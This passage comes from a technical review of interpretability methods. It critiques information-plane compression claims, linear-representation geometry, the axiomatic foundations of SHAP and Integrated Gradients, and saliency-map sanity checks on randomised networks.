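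Goldfeld and colleagues made the quantity meaningful in another way, by adding a little random noise to each neuron. The noise did not hurt accuracy on a standard test of handwritten digits, where networks with and without it made about 50 errors. I(X;T) was now finite, and it did sometimes fall during training. Whenever it fell, the activations for inputs of the same class were bunching together. The binned estimate for ordinary networks followed the same bunching. The 2017 plots had therefore measured clustering, which is real but depends on the distances between activations. Mutual information does not depend on those distances, since stretching or squeezing the activations leaves it unchanged, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had given this invariance as a reason for using it.

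Clustering has not turned out to explain generalisation either. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights of the noisy tanh network so that it could not form tight clusters, its accuracy rose from 97% to 98%. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed 20 sets of experiments. Six found a compression phase, five did not, and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv was a co-author of one of the five. Geiger found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one. He also noted that some published estimates violate the theorem that a later layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one. Readers can check for this from the plots alone, and a violation shows that the plotted numbers are not mutual information.

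The situation is much the same today. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) calls many of the earlier analyses unreliable, including on whether a compression phase exists. It studies networks whose activations take only two values, so that the mutual information is finite, and concludes that compression does not necessarily indicate better generalisation. The principle that a good representation discards what is irrelevant was never the problem, and researchers still use the framework. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), for example, applies it to the training of language models.

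### Angles between concepts

The word "direction" poses a similar difficulty in the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers had used it for the difference between two word vectors, for whatever a probe finds, and for a vector that changes the output when added to an activation. In 2024, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch formalized the hypothesis in a way that connects all three uses.

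A language model turns the text so far, x, into a context vector λ(x). Each possible next word y has its own vector γ(y), called its unembedding. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). A concept with two values, such as male and female, has a linear representation if changing only that concept always shifts the unembedding in the same direction. So γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) must both be positive multiples of a single vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the matching condition for contexts, which is that moving the context vector along the concept's direction must leave the probabilities of unrelated concepts unchanged.

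A concept can fail to meet this definition. If a model's shift from king to queen pointed in a quite different direction from its shift from man to woman, gender would have no linear representation in that model.

Angles are harder to define. If we replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x), where A is any invertible matrix, all the products λ(x)·γ(y) stay the same. The model therefore makes exactly the same predictions, but the angles between word vectors can change. For example, if one concept points along (1, 0) and another along (1, 1), they are 45° apart. The matrix that sends (a, b) to (a − b, b) turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. The model's behaviour doesn't favour either description, so "these concepts are orthogonal" means nothing unless a paper specifies how it measures angles.

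Park, Choe and Veitch answer with the causal inner product, a measure of angle under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. Under this measure, the direction a probe reads and the direction that steers the model are the same. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, says this gives the directions a clear causal interpretation.

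The definition makes independent concepts perpendicular by stipulation. In a space with d dimensions, some matrix A can make any d directions perpendicular, provided that none is a linear combination of the others. The claim that independent concepts are perpendicular can still be tested because Park, Choe and Veitch compute their A by whitening, which rescales the space until the vocabulary's vectors have the same spread in every direction. Whitening uses no list of concepts, so it could fail to make independent ones perpendicular.

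### Hierarchies, simplices and nonsense

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the framework to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and to relations between them. They derived that the vectors for a category's members, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form a simplex, which is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions. They also derived that the vector for a broader concept, such as animal, is perpendicular to the step from it to a narrower one, such as mammal. They tested 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, in Google's Gemma model and found the predicted structure.

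*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) found the same structure where it should not be. Made-up categories of random, unrelated concepts also formed simplices. Replacing the trained unembeddings with random vectors and applying the same whitening produced the same geometry. Vectors can therefore pass these tests even if the network has learned nothing about animals or language. The paper concludes that the results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

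The simplex result is easier to recognize as decorative. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie on a plane. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a handful of points practically always forms a simplex, so learning that the kinds of animal form one tells us very little. The 2025 conference version of the paper uses the term "polytope" instead, which is safer but rules out even less, since the region spanned by any finite set of points is a polytope.

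Orthogonality is less obvious, because the step from one random vector to another is not usually perpendicular to the first. But a category and its subcategory share words. Suppose a model knows four animals (dog, whale, trout and eel) whose vectors after whitening are perpendicular and of length 1. This is close to what happens with random vectors in many dimensions, where a typical cosine is about 0.02 if there are 2,000 of them. Let a concept's vector be the average over its words. Then:

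- animal is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)
- mammal, the average of dog and whale, is (½, ½, 0, 0)
- the step from animal to mammal is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼)

The dot product of the first and the last is 1/16 + 1/16 − 1/16 − 1/16 = 0, so they are perpendicular, as the theory predicts. Replacing mammal with a meaningless group, dog and trout, changes the step to (¼, −¼, ¼, −¼), and the product is again 0. The same happens for every subset of every list. Park and colleagues estimate their vectors more elaborately, but the averages show how orthogonality can come from the overlap between two lists of words, whatever the words mean.

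None of this makes the theorems false. Park and colleagues prove that if individual features have vectors with certain properties, the geometry must follow. But the controls show that the geometry would be there even if the features had no such vectors, so finding it is no evidence that they do.

The claim about individual features is the more valuable part of the work, and a test could show it to be false. A researcher can estimate a vector for "mammal" from half of the mammals in WordNet and check whether it distinguishes the other half from other animals. There would be no reason to expect this to work for a group of animals chosen at random, so this test depends on what the words mean, unlike the orthogonality test.

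### Where linearity holds

The original definition of linearity is all or nothing, and real networks rarely satisfy it exactly. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) use a graded version in *How are linear representations learned?* If a network sees red and blue squares and circles, subtracting its average activation for red circles from its average for red squares gives one estimate of the direction for shape, and doing the same for the blue ones gives another. The cosine similarity of the two estimates, α, is 1 if shape is linear in the formal sense, and lower if the direction depends on colour.

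Yang and colleagues link α to a measurable quantity, the error rate of a shape probe trained only on red objects and tested on blue ones. Under mild assumptions, this error rate is roughly Φ(−rα), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is half the distance between the blue squares and blue circles, measured in standard deviations. If r is 2, the error rate is about 2% when α = 1, 16% when α = 0.5, and 50%, no better than guessing, when α = 0.

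They also derive how linear a concept should become in a simple model, a linear network that learns two concepts. Let ν be the strength of the part of the data that depends on the particular combination of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the part that depends on shape alone. With ν₁ for the inputs and ν₂ for the training targets, α ends up at

(1 − √(ν₁ν₂)) / (1 + √(ν₁ν₂))

If ν₁ = 0.5 and ν₂ = 0.08, α is 0.67. If the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, ν₂ is zero and α reaches 1, which agrees with earlier proofs that linearity becomes perfect. In an image network trained on pictures of simple shapes, α levelled off well below 1.

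The theory also predicts that nonlinear functions such as ReLU weaken linearity, so a concept looks less linear just after the function than just before it. Yang and colleagues found evidence of this in Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3, where removing nonlinearities made probes transfer better. How linear a concept appears therefore depends partly on where in a layer one reads the activation, which the phrase "represented linearly" doesn't specify.

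The value of α can also depend on the choice of coordinates. Parallel vectors stay parallel under every invertible matrix A, so α = 1 is a fact about the model in any coordinates. A value of 0.7 is not, because the matrix that opened 45° into 90° would turn it into 0. The probe's error rate gives such a value a meaning, but only for probes built in the same coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a similar point more generally, treating the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. If researchers treat all invertible changes of coordinates as harmless, they can talk about parallel directions but not about angles. Allowing only rotations lets them talk about angles too, but they then need a reason to exclude the other changes.

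### Unit, estimator and a case where the word does not apply

These disputes suggest that when a paper names a quantity after a familiar word, it should state the unit, the estimator, and what observation would show that the word doesn't apply. For α, the unit is the cosine of an angle in stated coordinates, the estimator is a difference of averages, and the word "linear" doesn't apply if the direction for red objects is useless for blue ones.

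Authors are most likely to get the third item wrong. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby could have filled in all three. They measured in bits, they described their 30 bins, and they would presumably have said that there was no compression if the curve had not fallen. But the curve can also fall when nothing has been compressed, as it does for the four outputs that move towards 0 and 1, and their third answer would not rule this out.

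A more informative test is to calculate the number for a case where everyone agrees that the word doesn't apply. For example, multiplying an activation by ten doesn't add information about the input, and dogs and trout together don't make up a kind of animal. If the result is what it would be for a case where the word does apply, the number measures something else. Both checks take a few lines of arithmetic and don't require a trained network, so authors can run them before the main experiment.

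This standard allows scientists to use proxies, as they often do when they measure what they can and hope that it tracks what they care about, as long as they name the proxies correctly. Binned entropy is easy to compute and tracks clustering well, and Goldfeld and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. Once they described it as a measure of clustering, the disagreement between tanh and ReLU networks became much less puzzling, because there is no reason every network should form clusters.

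Redefining a quantity is riskier than renaming it. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a version of the theory that shows clear compression phases in many settings where the standard version does not, including ReLU networks. The new quantity may well be better, but the return of the expected curve cannot establish that, because researchers could also have obtained the curve by choosing different bins. The quantity would also need to stay flat in a network that demonstrably discards nothing.

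## What axioms and theorems prove about feature attribution

There are many ways to divide the credit for a network's output among its inputs. Researchers can't easily test which way is right, because nobody knows the true contribution of each input. "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" and "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced the well-known attribution methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients, therefore argue from axioms. Each paper lists properties that a reasonable method should have and states a theorem that only one method has them all. The theorems are correct, apart from some gaps that other researchers have since closed, but they prove less about a network than their wording suggests.

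### The Shapley value

SHAP builds on a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings. Let v(S) be what a group S of the players would earn without the others. Suppose the n players arrive one at a time in a random order, and record how much the earnings rise when player i arrives. Player i's Shapley value is the average of this rise over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

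The sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole team earns, minus what an empty team earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets zero.
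- Additivity: if the team plays two games, each player's share of the combined earnings is the sum of the player's shares in the two games.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) includes a short proof that four axioms determine each player's share in any game. The proof starts with a game whose value is 1 if everyone in some group T is present, and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives players outside T zero, symmetry gives members of T equal shares, and efficiency makes each of those shares 1/|T|. Every game is a weighted sum of games like this one, so additivity determines the shares in all of them.

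### One theorem, two answers

To apply this to a model f, researchers treat the features as players and f(x) as the earnings of the whole team. They also need v(S) for every smaller group S, but most models cannot run with some of their features missing. Two common value functions keep the features in S at their actual values, fill in the others from the data, and average the outputs. The interventional value function draws the other features at random without regard to S, while the conditional one draws them only from cases that match the features in S.

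Suppose a model outputs its first feature, f(x) = x₁, and the second feature is always a copy of the first, x₂ = x₁. x₁ averages 1 and equals 3 for the input in question.

| Features in S | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ | 3 | 3 |
| x₂ | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

With the interventional function, x₁ adds 2 whether it arrives first or second, and x₂ adds nothing, so the scores are (2, 0). With the conditional function, whichever feature arrives first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so the scores are (1, 1).

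Both pairs of scores satisfy all four axioms. In the interventional game, x₂ is a dummy, so it must get zero. In the conditional game, x₁ and x₂ are symmetric, so they must get the same score. The theorem guarantees a unique answer once v is fixed, but it doesn't help anyone choose v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the variety of value functions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". This conclusion is a bit strong, since the theorem still rules out every other way of dividing up a given v, but it is right about the choice between (2, 0) and (1, 1), which the theorem can't settle.

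Sundararajan and Najmi also show how unstable conditional scores can be. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes, and the seven features it ignored, out of ten, still had nonzero conditional scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would give all ten features identical scores, because no two patients would then share an exact value, and any single feature would identify the patient. Information bottleneck researchers had the same difficulty with exact activations, and the remedy is similar. Sundararajan and Najmi counted patients as matching if their values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, but the scores depended on which threshold they used.

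### Explaining the model or the data

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that neither value function is satisfactory. Conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists. Adding a third copy of x₁ to the data in the example would change the scores from (1, 1) to (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) without changing the model. Two auditors checking the same model for fairness could therefore disagree about how much a sensitive feature matters.

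Interventional scores avoid this problem, but they require running the model on inputs that could never occur, such as x₁ = 3 with x₂ = 1. A model's behaviour on such inputs may be arbitrary, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work on models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the scores hide the discrimination. They also point out that KernelSHAP, a popular algorithm, is meant to estimate conditional scores but assumes that features are independent, so in effect it computes interventional ones.

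The other criticisms apply to both versions. Game theorists have called additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, because adding two games together has no obvious meaning. The scores can also mislead. If f(x) = x₁x₂ and the features are independent and average zero, then at x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0.01 the output is 1 and each feature gets ½. These equal scores would mislead someone who wants to know which feature to change, because adding 1 to x₂ raises the output by 100 and adding 1 to x₁ raises it by only 0.01. They are still defensible, since doubling either feature doubles the output.

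An attribution score can mislead even when the model has only one feature. Let f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a standard normal distribution, so that the average output is 0. At x = 1, the output is 2 and the feature's score is +2. The function peaks there, so raising x would lower the output, although the positive score may suggest the opposite.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice of value function depends on the purpose. An applicant refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model responds to, so interventional scores are appropriate. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about one particular model, so sharing credit among correlated genes makes sense.

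To test the loan case, they trained a logistic regression, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set the features to their average values in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. For the gene case, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and they found more of the 40 with the conditional ranking.

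The loan experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because no other ranking could have beaten the interventional one. In a linear model, the interventional score of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its coefficient and μᵢ its average, and this is exactly how much the model's log-odds fall when the feature is set to its average. The result of the gene experiment was not guaranteed in this way. However, Chen and colleagues also found that interventional scores did better when they fitted the model with a method that spreads weight among correlated genes, so changing the model is an alternative to changing the value function.

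Their reply seems right, but it concedes the main point, because it settles the choice by purpose rather than by axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi want the dummy axiom to apply to the model itself, so that a feature the model ignores always gets zero. This would exclude the conditional scores, and Chen and colleagues reject it as a general rule because of cases like the genes. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) shows how to combine the two kinds of score. In the example, one could write (1, 1) as (2, 0), for the model, plus (−1, 1), for the dependence between the features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

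People who choose to explain the model have a further problem, because retraining on the same data might produce g(x) = x₂. This model makes the same predictions as f on all real inputs but has interventional scores of (0, 2). *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking faithful to each model would flip between f and g, so it would not be stable, and a ranking that left the features tied would not be complete. Lean has checked the proof, whose core is four lines long. The theorem is easy to prove, and its value lies in the definitions.

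### Integrated Gradients and its reference input

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is a simple attribution, but it can miss features that matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference input x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

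IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

In the example, with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1.

The method satisfies completeness, meaning the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). It also satisfies linearity, so the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores. Features that the function ignores get a score of zero. Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, and so do two features with equal values and interchangeable roles. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could think of no experimental test that separated the faults of the attribution method from those of the network or the altered data.

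*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along some route from a baseline x′ to the input x, satisfy its axioms other than symmetry, and that the straight line is the only route that also preserves symmetry. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the first claim is false as stated. The claim relied on a theorem about sharing costs, which assumes that higher demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so the axioms also allow routes that double back on themselves. The 2022 paper repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no feature gets a negative score if the output never falls on the way from x′ to x. The second claim also had counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations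 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) fixed it by also requiring that scores stay the same when a feature's units change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

SHAP's uniqueness claim had a similar gap. The SHAP paper stated that its other axioms made symmetry redundant, but Sundararajan and Najmi showed that always adding the features in one fixed order also satisfies those axioms. For the model x₁x₂x₃, when all three features are 1 but are nearly always 0 in the data, that rule gives practically all the credit to the last feature added, while the Shapley value gives each feature about a third. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restores uniqueness by adding back a symmetry condition.

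These were honest errors in theorems that mattered to the argument, and correcting them changed no scores. Even the corrected theorems give no basis for choosing between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. For example, let f(x) = min(x₁, x₂), with reference input (0, 0) and actual input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0), because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight line between the two inputs. The Shapley value with the same reference input gives (½, ½), because neither feature raises the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call preferring one answer "somewhat subjective".

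The theorems also take the reference input as given. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that conveys no signal, such as a black image. But the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is then zero for every black pixel, so a blackbird's black pixels get no credit for identifying it. Being able to choose the reference input can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using one with the same age as the loan applicant, so that the scores cover only things the applicant can change.

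### Metrics that depend on the same choice

Measuring which attributions work best may not settle these choices, because the result can depend on how the measurement is set up. The Deletion metric, for example, replaces an image's pixels in order of their scores and records how quickly the network's output for the predicted class drops. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) compared more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image network with over 2,000 images, and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels.

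Even in a linear model, which attribution method ranks features best can depend on how the features are perturbed. Suppose the weights are 1 and 3 and the feature values are 6 and 1. Setting the first feature to zero changes the output by 6, and setting the second to zero changes it by 3, so a good method should rank the first feature higher. Adding noise that averages ½ to each feature instead changes the output by an average of ½ for the first and 1½ for the second, so a good method should rank the second higher. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, replacing features with zeros favours Integrated Gradients and several similar methods, while adding uniform noise favours the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it.

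The reverse metric, Insertion, starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels and restores the original ones in order. It ranks the methods more consistently, but 80% of its score accumulates while the image is still unlike anything in the training data. Replacements that removed more information tended to produce images less like the training data. Most replacements weren't neutral, because the network confidently assigned a class to images made only of replacement pixels. Picard and colleagues propose using a replacement image optimised to activate none of the features in the network's second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off but makes the metric depend on the network.

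### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) starts from the question a user wants to answer, such as whether a slightly higher value of a feature would raise the output, or whether the output responds to small changes in that feature at all. The user sees only the attribution scores and must decide between two possible behaviours of the model near the input x.

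The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP meet both conditions. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense. In the copied-feature example, it gives x₂ a score of 1 although x₂'s own function is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave it to future work.

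The first assumption is that some of the reference inputs lie outside the small neighbourhood of x that the question is about. A single training example outside it is enough. The second is that the class of possible models contains models that behave in either way near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

Let specificity be the chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity the chance of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

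specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

for any rule the user might apply to the scores. Flipping a coin already achieves a total of 1.

The proof is easiest to see with one feature. Let the reference input be 0 and the actual input 4, and consider three models:

- The output rises by ½ per unit throughout.
- It rises by 1 per unit until x = 3, then falls by 1 per unit.
- It rises by 1 per unit until x = 2, then stays flat.

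All three models output 0 at the reference input and 2 at x = 4, so completeness gives the feature a score of 2 in each. But near x = 4 the first model is rising, the second is falling and the third is flat, so their gradients (½, −1 and 0) distinguish them. With more features, linearity reduces the problem to the single-feature case. Bending the curve outside the neighbourhood of x can always produce any desired score without changing anything near x.

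This is a worst case, and training might rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also average over a simple family of models. The family includes the curves f(x) = ax² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. The slope at x = 1 is positive if a is above ½. If the reference values average 0 and their squares average more than ½, the score is positive only when a is above a threshold greater than 2. The score therefore has the wrong sign whenever a is between ½ and 2, which happens about 29% of the time.

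They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, took 20 test examples, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to find the true answers. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were almost always close to random guessing. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image results may be less damaging than they seem, because each question was about a single pixel, and people usually read saliency maps by region.

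### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model on altered inputs. To find out whether it responds to a feature, a user can sample n nearby values and check whether the output changes. If the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, a response of size ε within a distance δ will show up with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

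With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect it 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to push the detection rate above 90%. That is still not many for attribution, since the paper's own SHAP estimates for tabular data, with 500 subsets and 100 background samples, could take up to 50,000 runs.

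The impossibility theorem passes the removal test. Without it, the experiments would show only that two methods did badly on eight datasets, and a defender could reply that a better reference input, a more exact estimate or a new method satisfying the same axioms would do better. The theorem rules out all three as general solutions, because it holds for every complete and linear method and every reference distribution that meets the first assumption. It also shows that a solution would have to change the axioms or the range of possible models. In linear models, for example, the scores do reveal local behaviour.

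The theorem can still become decorative when people cite it loosely. It concerns what users can infer from attribution methods that satisfy its requirements, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published in July 2026, instead summarises it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The survey's own proposal is more useful. It traces disagreements between methods to five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path, the way of altering inputs, and the rule for passing credit back through the layers. It also offers a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. Such reporting is needed because methods often disagree. In a comparison the survey cites, of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. With the choices reported,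 a reader could see that (2, 0) and (1, 1) came from different value functions, not different models. The reader still couldn't learn from either pair what happens when x₁ changes slightly in a complicated network, so authors should also state which question their scores are meant to answer and test some of the answers by running the model.

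## Testing saliency maps and probes on networks with random weights

Researchers can also test a method by applying it where there is nothing to find. The best-known example comes from brain imaging. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They ran a standard analysis, which divides the scan into small blocks called voxels and checks whether each voxel's signal differed between the photographs and the rests in between. A voxel counted as active if chance would produce such a difference less than once in a thousand tests. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 counted as active, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

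With that many tests, noise alone should produce about eight active voxels. The analysis also smooths the scan, so neighbouring voxels share their noise and false positives tend to form clusters. Standard corrections require stronger evidence for each voxel when many are tested. When Bennett and colleagues applied two such corrections, no active voxels remained, even at lenient settings. In a longer journal version with the same title, they counted how many brain-scan papers from 2008 had made a correction, and in the journal *NeuroImage* it was 193 of 260. The salmon scan showed that an uncorrected analysis can find activity where there is none, but it didn't show that the other 67 papers were wrong.

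*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" to mean any explanation that an analysis produces for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Its simplest example gives BERT random weights and correlates the activations with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05, but so many are tested that the usual corrections would probably leave none of them significant. The harder cases are effects that appear in networks with random weights but are far too large to be chance. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help there, because the effect is real and the mistake is attributing it to training.

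### Saliency maps after randomisation

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps change when a network loses what it has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input. In another, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network to over 95% accuracy on them. Such a network can only memorise its training data, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces the same map for a trained and a random network, its maps can't help anyone debug the trained one.

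They tested these methods:

- the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad, which averages it over noisy copies of the image
- gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value
- Integrated Gradients
- guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient
- GradCAM, which weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their gradients
- Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map

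Adebayo and colleagues ran their tests on Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and on smaller networks that classify images of handwritten digits and clothing. They compared maps using the rank correlation of the pixel scores (with and without their signs), a measure of edge patterns, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.

The gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, since their maps hardly changed as the network's weights were randomised. Their maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that involves no network. On X-rays of children's bones, guided backpropagation gave practically the same map for a trained network and a random one. That result may be partly due to a bug that Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) reported in *When Explanations Lie*. The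 bug, in the original code, kept the guided maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Their own maps still barely changed when they randomised the later layers, which do the final classifying, so the guided maps still fail the test for those layers.

A bird was still visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost immediately when they were included. This happens because both methods multiply gradients by the input (or, for Integrated Gradients, by its difference from the reference input). Suppose four pixels have the values (0, 0, 5, 9), and their gradients are (3, −2, 1, −1) in the trained network and (−1, 4, −1, 2) in a random one. The products are (0, 0, 5, −9) and (0, 0, −5, 18). The pixels have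 the same order by size in both cases, so the maps look much the same, but both nonzero signs have flipped. Integrated Gradients can therefore satisfy its axioms and still produce a map of an untrained network that looks like an explanation.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the ReLU was active when the network processed the image. Guided backpropagation also requires the value coming back to be positive. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in a random network with one layer of sufficiently many convolutional filters, this extra condition makes the saliency map approximate the input image, whichever class the user asks about.

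A small example shows the main idea of the proof. Let w be a random filter applied to an image patch y = (1, 0). The filter is active only if w·y > 0, which means its first entry is positive. If the weights have variance 1, the first entries of the active filters average about 0.8. Their second entries average 0 because they are negative as often as positive. The average active filter is therefore (0.8, 0), which points in the same direction as the patch. The same is true for any patch, since random filters have no preferred direction.

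The gradient is a weighted sum of the active filters, and each filter's weight is its connection to the chosen class. These weights are also random, so in an ordinary gradient the positive and negative terms cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the sum points towards the patch, and assembling the patches reconstructs the image.

The theorem covers only random weights, but Nie and colleagues extend the account less formally to trained networks. Trained filters respond to some patches and not to others, so the map shows the image with some parts missing. Filters in the first layer mostly respond to edges, which explains why the map resembles the output of an edge detector.

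Their account also led to predictions that could have failed. The number of filters needed for a good copy grows with the size of the filters. In a fully connected network, where every neuron takes the whole image as input, guided backpropagation should therefore produce noise unless the network is enormous. It did produce noise, and even 70,000 neurons applied to a shrunken image gave a worse copy than 64 convolutional filters. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, but a trained network classified it as a busby (a tall fur hat). The alteration changed the gradient map a great deal but barely changed the guided map.

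### One map for every class

Sixt and colleagues found a different cause of failure in methods that pass back a relevance score instead of a gradient. The best known of these methods is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). One common LRP rule divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to their positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, so the whole network multiplies it by a long product of such matrices.

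Sixt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, which fully connected layers meet, this product converges to a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix can be written as cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors, and multiplying it by any vector v gives (γ·v)c. The choice of class affects only v, and therefore only the number γ·v. Because saliency maps are rescaled for display, every class gets the same map c, except that the sign may flip.

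For example, suppose every layer has two neurons and uses the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The relevance for "cat" starts as (1, 0) and becomes (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.504, 0.496). The relevance for "dog" starts as (0, 1) and reaches (0.496, 0.504) after the same three layers, so the two vectors are already almost identical. If one of the two 0.4s were negative, the vectors would stay at right angles through any number of layers.

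The theorem assumes infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how close real networks come to convergence. They started with pairs of random relevance vectors at the top of two standard image networks and tracked how similar the vectors became as they moved down through the layers. For nearly all methods in the family, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99. In one picture, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same. One method, DeepLIFT, did not converge, because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged, as the theory predicted.

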